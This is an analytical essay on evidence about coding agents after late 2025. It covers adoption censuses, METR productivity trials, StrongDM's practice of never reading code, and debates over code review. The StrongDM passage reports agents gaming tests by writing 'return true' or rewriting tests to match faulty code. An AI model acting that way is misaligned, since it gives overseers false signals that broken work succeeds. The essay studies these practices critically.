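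The method detects little of Codex's work. The same snapshot has only 843 recognisable Codex commits, while AIDev, a separate collection of agents' pull requests, has 814,522 from Codex up to July 2025. Maintainers often squash the commits in a Codex pull request into one, which erases the agent's name. Claude Code shows the opposite pattern, with only 5,137 pull requests in AIDev. The census is therefore useful evidence about Claude Code but provides almost no evidence about GPT-5.1 in Codex.

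### Why the two totals can't be subtracted

| | October 2025 snapshot | April 2026 snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code commits | 850,157 | 886,122 |
| Period they cover | 8 months from March 2025 | December 2025 to April 2026 |
| Average per month | 106,000 | 177,000 |

The monthly average rose by two-thirds, but the totals are compatible with either a jump in November or growth that slowed down. Claude Code was new in early 2025, so its eight-month average is much lower than its level in the eighth month. If its commits had grown in a straight line from zero, they would have reached about 189,000 in the eighth month, more than the average for the following winter. If that growth had continued at the same rate, the winter average would have been about 283,000.

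The two snapshots also cover different repositories. If the first covered 1,000 projects and the second 1,300, and agents worked on 10% of the projects in each, the number of projects with agents would rise from 100 to 130 even if no project had changed how it worked. Each World of Code snapshot adds newly created and newly discovered repositories, so some of the apparent growth comes from covering more repositories.

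Each snapshot also misses many of the newest commits, because the archive takes time to collect them. In April 2026, the last month of the later snapshot, commits by agents and by people both appear to fall by about half. The same lag probably lowers the counts for autumn 2025 in the earlier snapshot, which are the most important baseline for a comparison. Khosravani and Mockus advise treating differences between snapshots as rough upper limits on growth.

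Some of the counts use different units. For GitHub Copilot, the census compares 92,276 projects that had a configuration file in December 2024 to 211,166 occurrences of such files in April 2026. One project can account for dozens of occurrences because each edited version of a file counts separately.

Claude Code, Jules, Replit and Aider also each have a later total within about 4% of their earlier one, which is odd because the tools had very different histories and the periods differ in length. Counting old commits again could produce this pattern, but Khosravani and Mockus compared the commits' identifiers and found no overlap. The similarity may be chance, but it is another reason not to rely on the difference between the totals.

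The census's chart shows monthly commits across all agents rising from 75,000 in December 2024 to 320,000 by mid-2025. Khosravani and Mockus report that monthly commits peaked at over 320,000 the following winter. If both figures count the same agents, total activity had nearly reached its winter peak before the November models were released.

In one monthly series, agents' share of commits, excluding ordinary bots, did rise steeply after November, from 1.6% in December to 6.7% in March. The series covers the 315,426 projects with at least one agent commit in the later snapshot, and this selection automatically produces part of the rise. A project that first used an agent in March is included from December, though it had no agent commits then. If a quarter of the projects started using agents in each of the four months, and agents always made 6.7% of a project's commits from then on, the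 overall share would be 1.7% in December, 3.4% in January, 5.0% in February and 6.7% in March, even though no project increased its reliance on agents after starting.

### The pickup at the start of 2026

In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of changing coverage by following a fixed list of 128,018 GitHub projects drawn up in August 2025. Every project had at least ten stars, 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and some activity in the previous three months. The researchers searched the projects for traces of 63 agents and dated each project's adoption from the earliest trace. By 21 February 2026, 22% of the projects showed traces, and they estimated that up to 29% had used agents.

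The adoption curve steepens at the end of February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, and again in mid-May. It flattens somewhat from September to December, then steepens sharply at the start of 2026. Robbes and colleagues consider this last change consistent with the improved models of late 2025, such as Opus 4.5.

This is the best adoption evidence for Willison's account, because the timing fits the holiday experiments he described. The increase also differs between tools. Claude's curve has all of these bends, and Codex's appears to turn upwards in 2026, while Copilot's is more regular. Copilot users had holidays too, so free time alone doesn't fully explain the increase. But some of them could use Claude models inside Copilot, as Woolf had done with Sonnet 4.5, so the difference between tools may have as much to do with the harness as the model.

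It is less clear that adoption became faster than ever. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), by the same team, estimated that 15% to 19% of GitHub projects showed traces of agents in mid-October 2025. Adoption was very limited at the start of 2025, so it had grown by roughly 1.6 to 2.0 percentage points a month. From mid-October to late February 2026, it grew by 1.7 to 2.3 points a month. The average pace barely changed, though the second figure could hide a slow autumn and a fast January. Changes in the detection rules could also explain some of the difference.

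The curve leaves out projects started over the holidays because the list of projects dates from August 2025. New projects are the most likely to use agents. Among the youngest tenth of projects on the list, 26% had agent files or mentioned them in their settings, compared with 8% of the oldest tenth.

Each project also counts only once, when it first shows a trace of agent use. Claude Code did much of the work on Datasette's permissions in October, so a later change in how Willison used agents on Datasette would not change the adoption curve. If agents crossed a threshold, existing users could delegate much more to them while the number of adopters stayed the same.

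### METR's two experiments on speed

Adoption figures don't show whether AI helps developers finish their work sooner. METR tested whether it does in a trial from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them faster. Robbes and colleagues note that the participants used the code editor Cursor interactively, rather than handing over whole tasks, and accepted only 44% of what it generated. The trial is now mainly useful as evidence that developers can misjudge how AI affects their speed.

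METR began a second experiment in August 2025, three months before the November models came out. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, who had a median of ten years' experience and worked on 143 repositories. Ten of the 57 had taken part in the first trial. The developers again chose their tasks before METR assigned each one to be done with or without AI.

| Experiment and group | Effect of AI on time per task | Confidence interval |
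|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, ten returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero effect, even though the returning developers' result looks like a complete reversal. The ten who came back may also differ from those who didn't.

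METR itself distrusts these estimates, mainly because more developers did not want to work without AI and so declined to take part (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to agree to work without AI.

Those who did take part often held back the tasks that suited AI best. Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR they kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks METR assigned to be done without AI.

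Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. The average saving is 30%. If the developer submits the first six but only one of the other four, the experiment will measure an average saving of 17%.

Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to record their time, because they worked on other things while an agent was busy. Someone who supervises three agents for an hour might record either an hour or 20 minutes for each task. Recording an hour for each would hide most of the benefit of working in parallel. Some developers also said that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote, so comparing the times doesn't always mean comparing equal work.

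METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. It believes AI was probably speeding up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. The refusals suggest that developers had come to value AI highly, but they can't show that AI made developers faster, because participants in the first trial also thought well of AI while it was slowing them down.

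In an independent reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated that AI sped up work by 6% overall, but by 12% on tasks that developers had predicted would go much faster with it. Developers made these predictions before they knew whether they could use AI. The developer with the largest estimated gain was 25% faster. These estimates cover only the tasks developers were willing to submit, so they don't solve the main problem with METR's experiment.

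### Splitting the experiment at November

METR gave no separate estimates for the tasks before and after the November releases. Others could calculate them from the public data, but the results would be imprecise. For the new developers, the interval on the existing estimate is 24 percentage points wide. If each period had half the tasks, each interval would be about 34 points wide, and the difference between the periods would be uncertain by about 24 points either way. The saving would have had to rise from about 4% to nearly 30% for the change to be distinguishable from chance.

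The selection problem would probably get worse at the same time. If Opus 4.5 worked so well in December that a developer stopped submitting the tasks that suited it best, the remaining tasks would show a smaller benefit from AI, so a better model could lower the measured speed-up.

### A newer model against an older one

METR has since tried a design that doesn't ask anyone to give up AI. In its pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, participants had eight hours to make the same script run faster. The script fine-tuned a model, or trained an existing model further. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, which is 1.8 times as fast.

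The result may overstate the newer model's advantage, because progress on such a task may slow down towards the end. Suppose people with the older model cut the script's running time by 50% after four hours and 52% after eight. Someone with the newer model who reached 52% after 4.4 hours would also count as 1.8 times as fast, although people with the older model had been within two percentage points of that result since the fourth hour. One optimisation task is also a narrow sample of what programmers do.

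The pilot can't show what happened in November 2025, since both models were released later. It suggests that a new model can still make a considerable difference to people who already work with a capable one.

Estimates of how much AI tools add to the value of people's work rose over the year that includes November 2025. Respondents to a survey that METR (2026) published in May estimated that the tools multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast a factor of 2.5 for March 2027. They reported a larger effect on speed, with a median of 3 times.

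The March 2025 figure depends on memory, and people impressed by today's tools may underrate the old ones. That month also falls within METR's first trial, when AI was making experienced developers slower. The results don't strictly conflict, because the trial measured speed rather than value and studied a different group. METR also has some doubts about the size of the reported gains. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in that trial had been about AI's effect on their speed.

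### How much code AI writes

On the Lenny's Newsletter podcast in April 2026, Willison said he had not typed about 95% of the code he produced. He was discussing companies that forbid programmers to type code, a policy he said he would have thought crazy six months earlier. Six months earlier was October 2025, so the remark supports his claim that something important changed for him over the winter. When he returned to the podcast, he put the figure at 98%. In September 2026, Anthropic put the figure for its own code at over 90%.

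The increase in the agent's share of the code from 95% to 98% could reflect a larger change than it seems. If Willison types 100 lines by hand in both cases, the agent's output rises from 1,900 lines to 4,900. But if he types fewer lines, the share can rise by the same amount while the total number of lines stays the same or falls.

His definition also includes code that he directs very closely. He gave the example of telling an agent to rename a variable or add a particular line, which he finds faster than typing. Under this definition, a developer could decide every line of a program and still count 95% of it as written by AI.

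### Half of engineers by the end of 2026

Willison also forecast on the podcast that half of engineers would have AI write 95% of their code by the end of 2026. If all engineers produce the same amount of code, AI would then write at least 47.5% of the total, even if the other half never used it.

Open-source projects were well short of that in the middle of the year. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports traces of AI in 17.2% of the pull requests that people and agents submitted to its sample of repositories between April and June. For the true share to be 47.5%, the method would have to miss almost two out of three AI-written pull requests. That is possible, since Robbes and colleagues found that 39% of projects with signs of agent configuration had no visible agent commits. A developer who hides the traces in one pull request may hide them in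 all.

The number of people who use AI is a smaller obstacle to the forecast than the share of their code they hand over to it. In the *Comprehension Audits* study, 202 of the 337 regular contributors had detectably used AI. But the forecast requires most such users to hand over nearly all of their code. In February 2026, even among projects with visible agent commits, only about 5% had agents taking part in most of their commits, and only 3% had agents taking part in three-quarters or more of them.

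The pull request figures end half a year before the forecast period does, and private companies may use agents more than open-source projects do. METR's survey asked about value and speed, so it doesn't show how much of the code agents wrote. On the public evidence, Willison was probably too optimistic about how quickly other engineers would delegate as much work to agents as he did.

### Why a larger share of code doesn't mean more output

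Agents tend to produce more code per change than people do. In Robbes and colleagues' sample, the median commit added 11 lines when a person worked alone and 31 when an agent helped. If agents help with 20% of commits, and these medians are typical, those commits account for about 41% of the added lines. Those lines may include useful features, tests or documentation, as well as the needlessly long code that Karpathy complained about.

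Code is also only part of a developer's work, which includes finding out what users need, agreeing on a design and checking the result. METR (2026) uses a formula to estimate how much faster coding raises an AI researcher's total output, and the same reasoning applies to software developers:

U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)).

Here U is the increase in total output, β is the share of time spent coding before AI, and g is how many times faster coding has become. The last term, σ, measures how easily extra code can make up for less of the other work. When σ is 0, every job needs code and other work in fixed proportions. When σ is high, a developer can get more done by shifting effort towards code, for instance by building three prototypes instead of holding a long meeting about one.

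For a developer who used to spend 30% of the time coding, the formula gives these increases in output:

| σ | Coding becomes 2 times as fast | Coding becomes 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.18 times | 1.37 times |
| 0.5 | 1.20 times | 1.58 times |
| 1 (as a limit) | 1.23 times | 2.00 times |
| 2 | 1.30 times | 3.70 times |

METR does not know which value of σ is right for AI research, so it tries a range. The choice matters a great deal only when the speed-up in coding is large. If σ is 0, even instant coding would raise this developer's output by only 43%. A programmer could therefore have AI write 98% of the code and finish projects only slightly sooner.

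The evidence on whether the extra code is worth having is mixed. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI work that passed its tests. Robbes and colleagues cite a study which found that projects adopting Cursor got work done faster in the first two months, but their code became increasingly complex and automatic checks produced a growing number of warnings. The census was more favourable, finding that developers later undid 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. But people may give agents the easier changes, and a useless feature can stay in a program for years.

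Epoch AI has tried to measure output in hours of human work instead of lines of code. Three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer, working alone and without AI, would need to reproduce each pull request merged into the public repository of OpenAI's Codex. Epoch AI then adds up the estimates for each contributor on each day. In a small but growing fraction of cases, a contributor's total for one day exceeds 24 hours.

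That is some evidence that a few engineers produce more than they could by hand, at least at a company that builds its own coding agent. The method counts the hours needed to reproduce the change as it stands, so needlessly long code can increase the total. The total also doesn't depend on whether users wanted a feature or will ever use it.

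## How the work of software engineers changed

Software companies organised much of their work around how long code took to write. Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, says the whole process was built around developers producing a few hundred lines a day. Designers settled the details in advance because spending three months building the wrong thing was an expensive mistake. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, quotes Harjot Gill, head of the code review company CodeRabbit, as saying that product managers used to filter ideas because engineers' time was so expensive. If an agent can build a first version in an afternoon, some of these habits are no longer worth the trouble. Willison's claim that the November models changed software engineering is partly about this shift, including which parts of the job now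 delay the rest and how a developer decides that software is ready to use.

### Typing, reading and checking

Typing code, reading it and checking that it works are separate tasks, and a developer can give up one without giving up the others. Suppose an online shop needs a refund button. A developer who has given up only typing tells an agent to add the button, then reads the new code and tries a refund. One who has also given up reading just runs the tests and tries a refund. One who has given up all three puts the button on the live site without testing it.

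In vibe coding, nobody looks at the code. *Vibe engineering* (Willison, 2025), published in October 2025, proposed its title as a name for the opposite practice, in which experienced professionals use language models to work faster but remain accountable for the result. "Agentic engineering" later became the more common name. Willison proposed the original name a month before the November releases, so the practice is older than his turning point.

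Willison's example of vibe coding is pwasm, a program he had AI write in January 2026 to run WebAssembly, a compact format for programs in web browsers. Months later he had Claude Opus 5.5 improve it over 42 commits with very little prompting, but he still says he wouldn't trust it at all. An example of agentic engineering is wrapture, a tool for testing and tracing Python programs. Its creator, Graham Dumpleton, had AI write all the code and documentation, but he directed the design and judged the output. Dumpleton, quoted in Willison (2026), says he had worked in this area of Python for a long time and knew exactly what the result had to be.

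| Way of working | Who types the code | Who reads it | How anyone knows it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | Developer | Developer, often a colleague | Tests and use |
| Agentic engineering | Agent | Developer | Review, tests and use |
| StrongDM's method | Agent | Nobody | Simulated users |
| Vibe coding | Agent | Nobody | Someone tries it |

### StrongDM's simulated company

StrongDM sells security software that controls which employees can use which of a company's systems. Willison expected security software to be the last thing a team would build from code nobody had read. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, by StrongDM's chief technology officer (McCarthy, 2026), gives two rules: people must not write the code, and they must not review it.

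The team soon found that ordinary tests were too easy to cheat. An agent could pass a narrow test by writing "return true", which reports success without doing any work, or rewrite a test to match faulty code. The team therefore wrote scenarios, each describing a user's task from start to finish, and often stored them outside the code base. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, compares this to hiring an outside testing team. A language model then judges how well the software did. The team measures "satisfaction", the share of all runs that would probably satisfy the user.

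StrongDM simulated a company to run these scenarios. In the podcast interview from Lenny's Newsletter, Willison described simulated employees who post requests in a Slack channel around the clock, such as asking for access to Jira, which tracks tasks. The product has to handle each request correctly. The simulated employees use a copy of Slack, the workplace chat service, because the real one limits how many requests a customer can make. StrongDM also has copies of Jira, three Google services, and Okta, which manages logins.

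Agents built the copies too. The team gave the agents each service's public documentation and judged each copy's compatibility by whether it worked with the popular software libraries for connecting to that service. The copy of Slack was a small program that cost almost nothing to run. The copies let the team run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous on a live service. McCarthy says engineers could always have built such copies, but nobody proposed it because they would obviously have cost too much.

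McCarthy's rule of thumb for the method is to spend at least $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens. Willison estimates that this comes to $20,000 a month per engineer and says the method would interest him far less at that price. On the podcast, he said he thought StrongDM was spending $10,000 a day on the simulated users.

### A team that stopped reading before November

StrongDM is a difficult case for a November turning point because Willison thought the company had stopped reading code in about August 2025. McCarthy says the AI team started on 14 July and wrote its "hands off" charter within an hour, but he describes the team's first experiment as an attempt to avoid writing code by hand. Both dates could be right if the team stopped writing code by hand in July and stopped reading it a few weeks later.

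When Willison visited in October, the three-person team was three months old and already had a working coding agent, copies of half a dozen services and a swarm of simulated testers. McCarthy credits a much earlier model, the version of Claude 3.5 that Anthropic released in October 2024. He says errors used to pile up over a long job until the program collapsed, but with that model agents began to "compound correctness rather than error".

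A team had stopped typing and reading code before GPT-5.1 or Opus 4.5 existed. But Willison saw a demonstration, and neither he nor McCarthy says how many faults reached customers. The team had also built an elaborate system to make up for its agents' mistakes. If an agent gets a job right 60% of the time and a perfect check rejects every failure, three independent attempts will produce a correct result 94% of the time. A team that can afford such checks can use a weaker model than a developer on a monthly subscription can.

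This fits the idea that developers cross the threshold at different times. The November models may have benefited most developers by letting them delegate serious work without first building a simulated company.

### The new bottlenecks

According to Willison, a team that used to need three weeks to build a feature from a specification may now need three hours. If the team also takes a week to agree on the feature and a week to test it, the whole job shrinks from five weeks to about two, almost all of it spent on deciding and testing.

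Senior technologists described the same problem at a retreat in Switzerland in June. Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026) reports that developers on some teams were producing far more, but the overall time to finish a piece of work had not improved. These teams now track time spent waiting for decisions separately from time spent producing code.

Willison often builds three prototypes of a feature where he might once have built one, but he isn't sure how to choose between them. He expects old-fashioned usability testing, where a developer watches a person use the software, to help, and he doubts that a chatbot clicking around would be as informative. StrongDM's simulated employees can show whether a request for access works, but not whether a real employee finds the screen confusing. Willison has also lost a professional advantage, because he was known for producing prototypes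 quickly and now anyone can.

Reviewing code has become slower relative to writing it. Osmani (2026) explains in *Agentic Code Review* that reviewers used to keep up because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. Agents now write code faster than seniors can read it. Kerner reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and half said that developers were opening at least 25% more pull requests than before they adopted AI tools. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review, so it benefits if people think review is the problem.

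### Estimates, interruptions and exhaustion

Willison says his 25 years of experience no longer help him estimate how long software takes to build. He might dismiss an idea because he expects it to take two weeks, when an agent could finish it in 20 minutes. He can't correct his old estimates by dividing them all by the same number, because going from two working weeks to 20 minutes is a speedup of about 240 times, while other jobs hardly get faster at all. He has to try a job with an agent to find out how much faster it will be.

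Interruptions matter less to Willison than they used to. Programmers traditionally want two to four uninterrupted hours because building a mental picture of the code takes time. He now needs only a couple of minutes at a time to tell an agent what to do next.

Willison can run four agents on four different problems, and by about 11 in the morning he is "wiped out for the day". Each prompt may take only two minutes, but he has to remember what each agent is doing and decide what should happen next. He has noticed this exhaustion especially since November. But he was already running several agents in parallel in October, so the new models didn't introduce this way of working.

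Some people Willison has spoken to lose sleep because they stay up to start more agent jobs, and he sees an element of gambling and addiction in this. The developer Tom Dale, whom Willison quoted in February, described near-manic episodes and compulsive use of agents. Others become listless because AI seems able to do anything. Willison and the hosts of another podcast named this feeling "Deep Blue". These accounts don't show how common such problems are, but they suggest that some developers have used the time agents saved to take on more work. Willison's own resolution for 2026 was to start as many new projects as he liked.

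### Polished software that nobody has used

A hundred commits, good documentation and thorough tests used to be a sign that somebody had taken care over a project, because they took effort to produce. Agents have removed most of that effort. Willison can now produce a project like this in half an hour, and says he can't tell it from a careful one by looking, even when it is his own.

Willison now cares more about whether people have used the software, and two weeks of daily use would impress him more than a complete set of tests. He labels many of his own releases "alpha", which usually means he hasn't used them yet. He thinks large companies should apply the same standard and buy a customer database only after at least two other large companies have used it successfully for six months. Agents can't shorten that six-month wait, so a newcomer with an excellent product may still struggle to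 sell it.

### Are mid-career engineers most exposed?

Willison also passed on a theory that mid-career engineers are in the most trouble. It came from a meeting of engineering executives held by Thoughtworks, an IT consultancy. The executives thought agents amplify the skills of experienced engineers and help beginners get started. On the podcast, Willison said that interns who once needed a month to become useful now need a week. According to the theory, mid-career engineers already have the knowledge that beginners gain from AI, but they lack the long experience that makes agents so useful to senior engineers.

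The meeting took place in Utah in February 2026. Fowler writes in *Future Of Software Development* that it followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what was said but not who said it. According to the findings, which Willison (2026) quoted that month, a somewhat different reason for concern is that many mid-level engineers started work during a decade-long hiring boom and may not have learned the fundamentals.

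Participants at the June retreat gave another reason. They said engineers with seven to ten years' experience were under the most strain because models now often exceed the skills those engineers had spent years mastering. Participants were also more pessimistic about juniors. According to the February findings, juniors were more profitable than ever, but in June people in at least six sessions feared that juniors would never develop good judgement if agents did the work they used to learn from. Both could be right, since a company can profit from its juniors this year and still have too few capable seniors in ten years.

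The Pragmatic Engineer also describes a "quiet crisis" among mid-level engineers, but it was reporting partly on the same Utah retreat, so it is not fully independent support. These are the opinions of people who attended two meetings, without figures on hiring, pay or job losses to support them. The theory could still come true because executives like these decide whom to hire.

Employment statistics for 2026 would support the theory if they showed mid-career engineers losing jobs or pay at a higher rate than both beginners and veterans. A count of layoffs would not be enough because, according to the February findings, mid-level engineers make up the bulk of the industry. If they are 60% of all engineers, they will be about 60% of those laid off even when everyone faces the same risk. A comparison would also have to separate the effect of agents from the end of the hiring boom, since companies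 that hired too many people during the boom might be cutting mid-career engineers anyway.

### Trust grows faster than checking

On the podcast in April, Willison said that professionals who use agents review the code very carefully. By 6 May, he had noticed that he no longer did this himself. He wrote that he wasn't reading every line that agents produced, even for production software, and that the distinction between vibe coding and agentic engineering had begun to blur, which upset him.

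Willison gives the example of a small piece of a web service that runs a database query and returns the results. He is confident that Claude Code will get this right and add tests and documentation, so he doesn't read the code. Then he feels guilty and wonders whether it is responsible to use code he hasn't read.

Willison compares a coding agent to another team in a large company. If that team provides a service for resizing images, he reads the instructions, tries it on a few images and looks at the code only if something goes wrong. But Claude Code, unlike a team, has no professional reputation to protect. He worries about the "normalization of deviance", in which people get used to a risky shortcut because nothing has gone wrong so far. Each time an agent works well without close monitoring, he may become more likely to trust it at the wrong moment.

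The problem is harder to notice because a developer who doesn't read the code doesn't know how often it is right. Suppose an agent's query returns the correct customers but also their home addresses, which the web page doesn't display. The page looks fine, so the developer counts the job as another success. The developer can therefore come to trust the agent more with every job even if it keeps making the same mistake.

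In Kerner's survey, only 26% of developers were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. About 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review the code those agents had written, and only 14% said they had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI code.

Willison had predicted that in 2026 attackers would hijack coding agents and cause real economic damage, in a disaster comparable to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In September he said this hadn't really happened. That is mildly reassuring, but ordinary faults in code that nobody has read may take much longer to surface.

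### Can tests and automated review replace reading?

Some experienced engineers think reading every line was never the only way to make software safe. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) withdrew his earlier advice to review all generated code. He says every change still needs some review and a person responsible for the decision to release it, but an agent can do much of the reviewing. At the June retreat, nobody could cite data on how many defects human reviewers catch.

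The best example for this side is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes how he used agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. The change added more than a million lines, too many for anyone to read carefully. Bun's tests, which make a million individual checks, were written in a third language, so they worked on both versions. The project also used adversarial review, in which reviewers try to prove the code wrong. When Sumner found a fault, he corrected the process that generated the code instead of repairing the code by hand. Claude Code has run on the new version since June, and according to Sumner hardly anyone noticed.

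Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. The checks also had gaps. *Opinion on Bun's RIIR* says that the day after the new code went into Bun's main version, someone reported that it failed a test by Miri, a tool that looks for operations whose results the Rust language doesn't define. But an automated tool found this problem, so it supports using several kinds of checks more than it supports reading a million lines of code.

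Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that the agents that write StrongDM's software and the models that judge it may miss the same faults. If two reviewers each miss 10 of a program's 100 faults, about one fault gets past both when their mistakes are independent, but all ten do when they miss the same ones. A StrongDM satisfaction score of 97% could also leave out an attack that nobody wrote a scenario for, and Willison himself says that approval from simulated testers doesn't make a product secure.

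Reading code also helps a team understand its own software. Ronacher, quoted in Willison (2026), says that having to read a colleague's code and ask questions was slow, but that some of that slowness maintained a shared understanding. As an example of what can happen without that reading, the developer Florian Herrengt describes a team that has tried four times to fix a bug. When someone asks where the data comes from, the engineer who worked on the feature has to ask Claude.

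People who want automatic checks to replace human code review would need to show that serious faults don't reach users more often as a result. A company could randomly choose which changes a person reads and which get only automatic checks, then count the serious faults from each group over the next six months. If 2% of the human-reviewed changes caused a serious fault, the company would need about 1,100 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4%. It should also plant some security faults, because real ones may stay hidden for longer than six months.

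People who think engineers should still read AI-written code would need to show that human reviewers catch enough additional faults to justify the time. METR's study gives them some support, because maintainers rejected much of the AI-written code that had passed the tests. However, METR did not test whether an AI reviewer would have raised the same objections.

Neither result would show whether a team still understands its software. To test this, the company could give engineers a fault that their agents had failed to fix and see whether those who had read the code repaired it sooner than those who hadn't.
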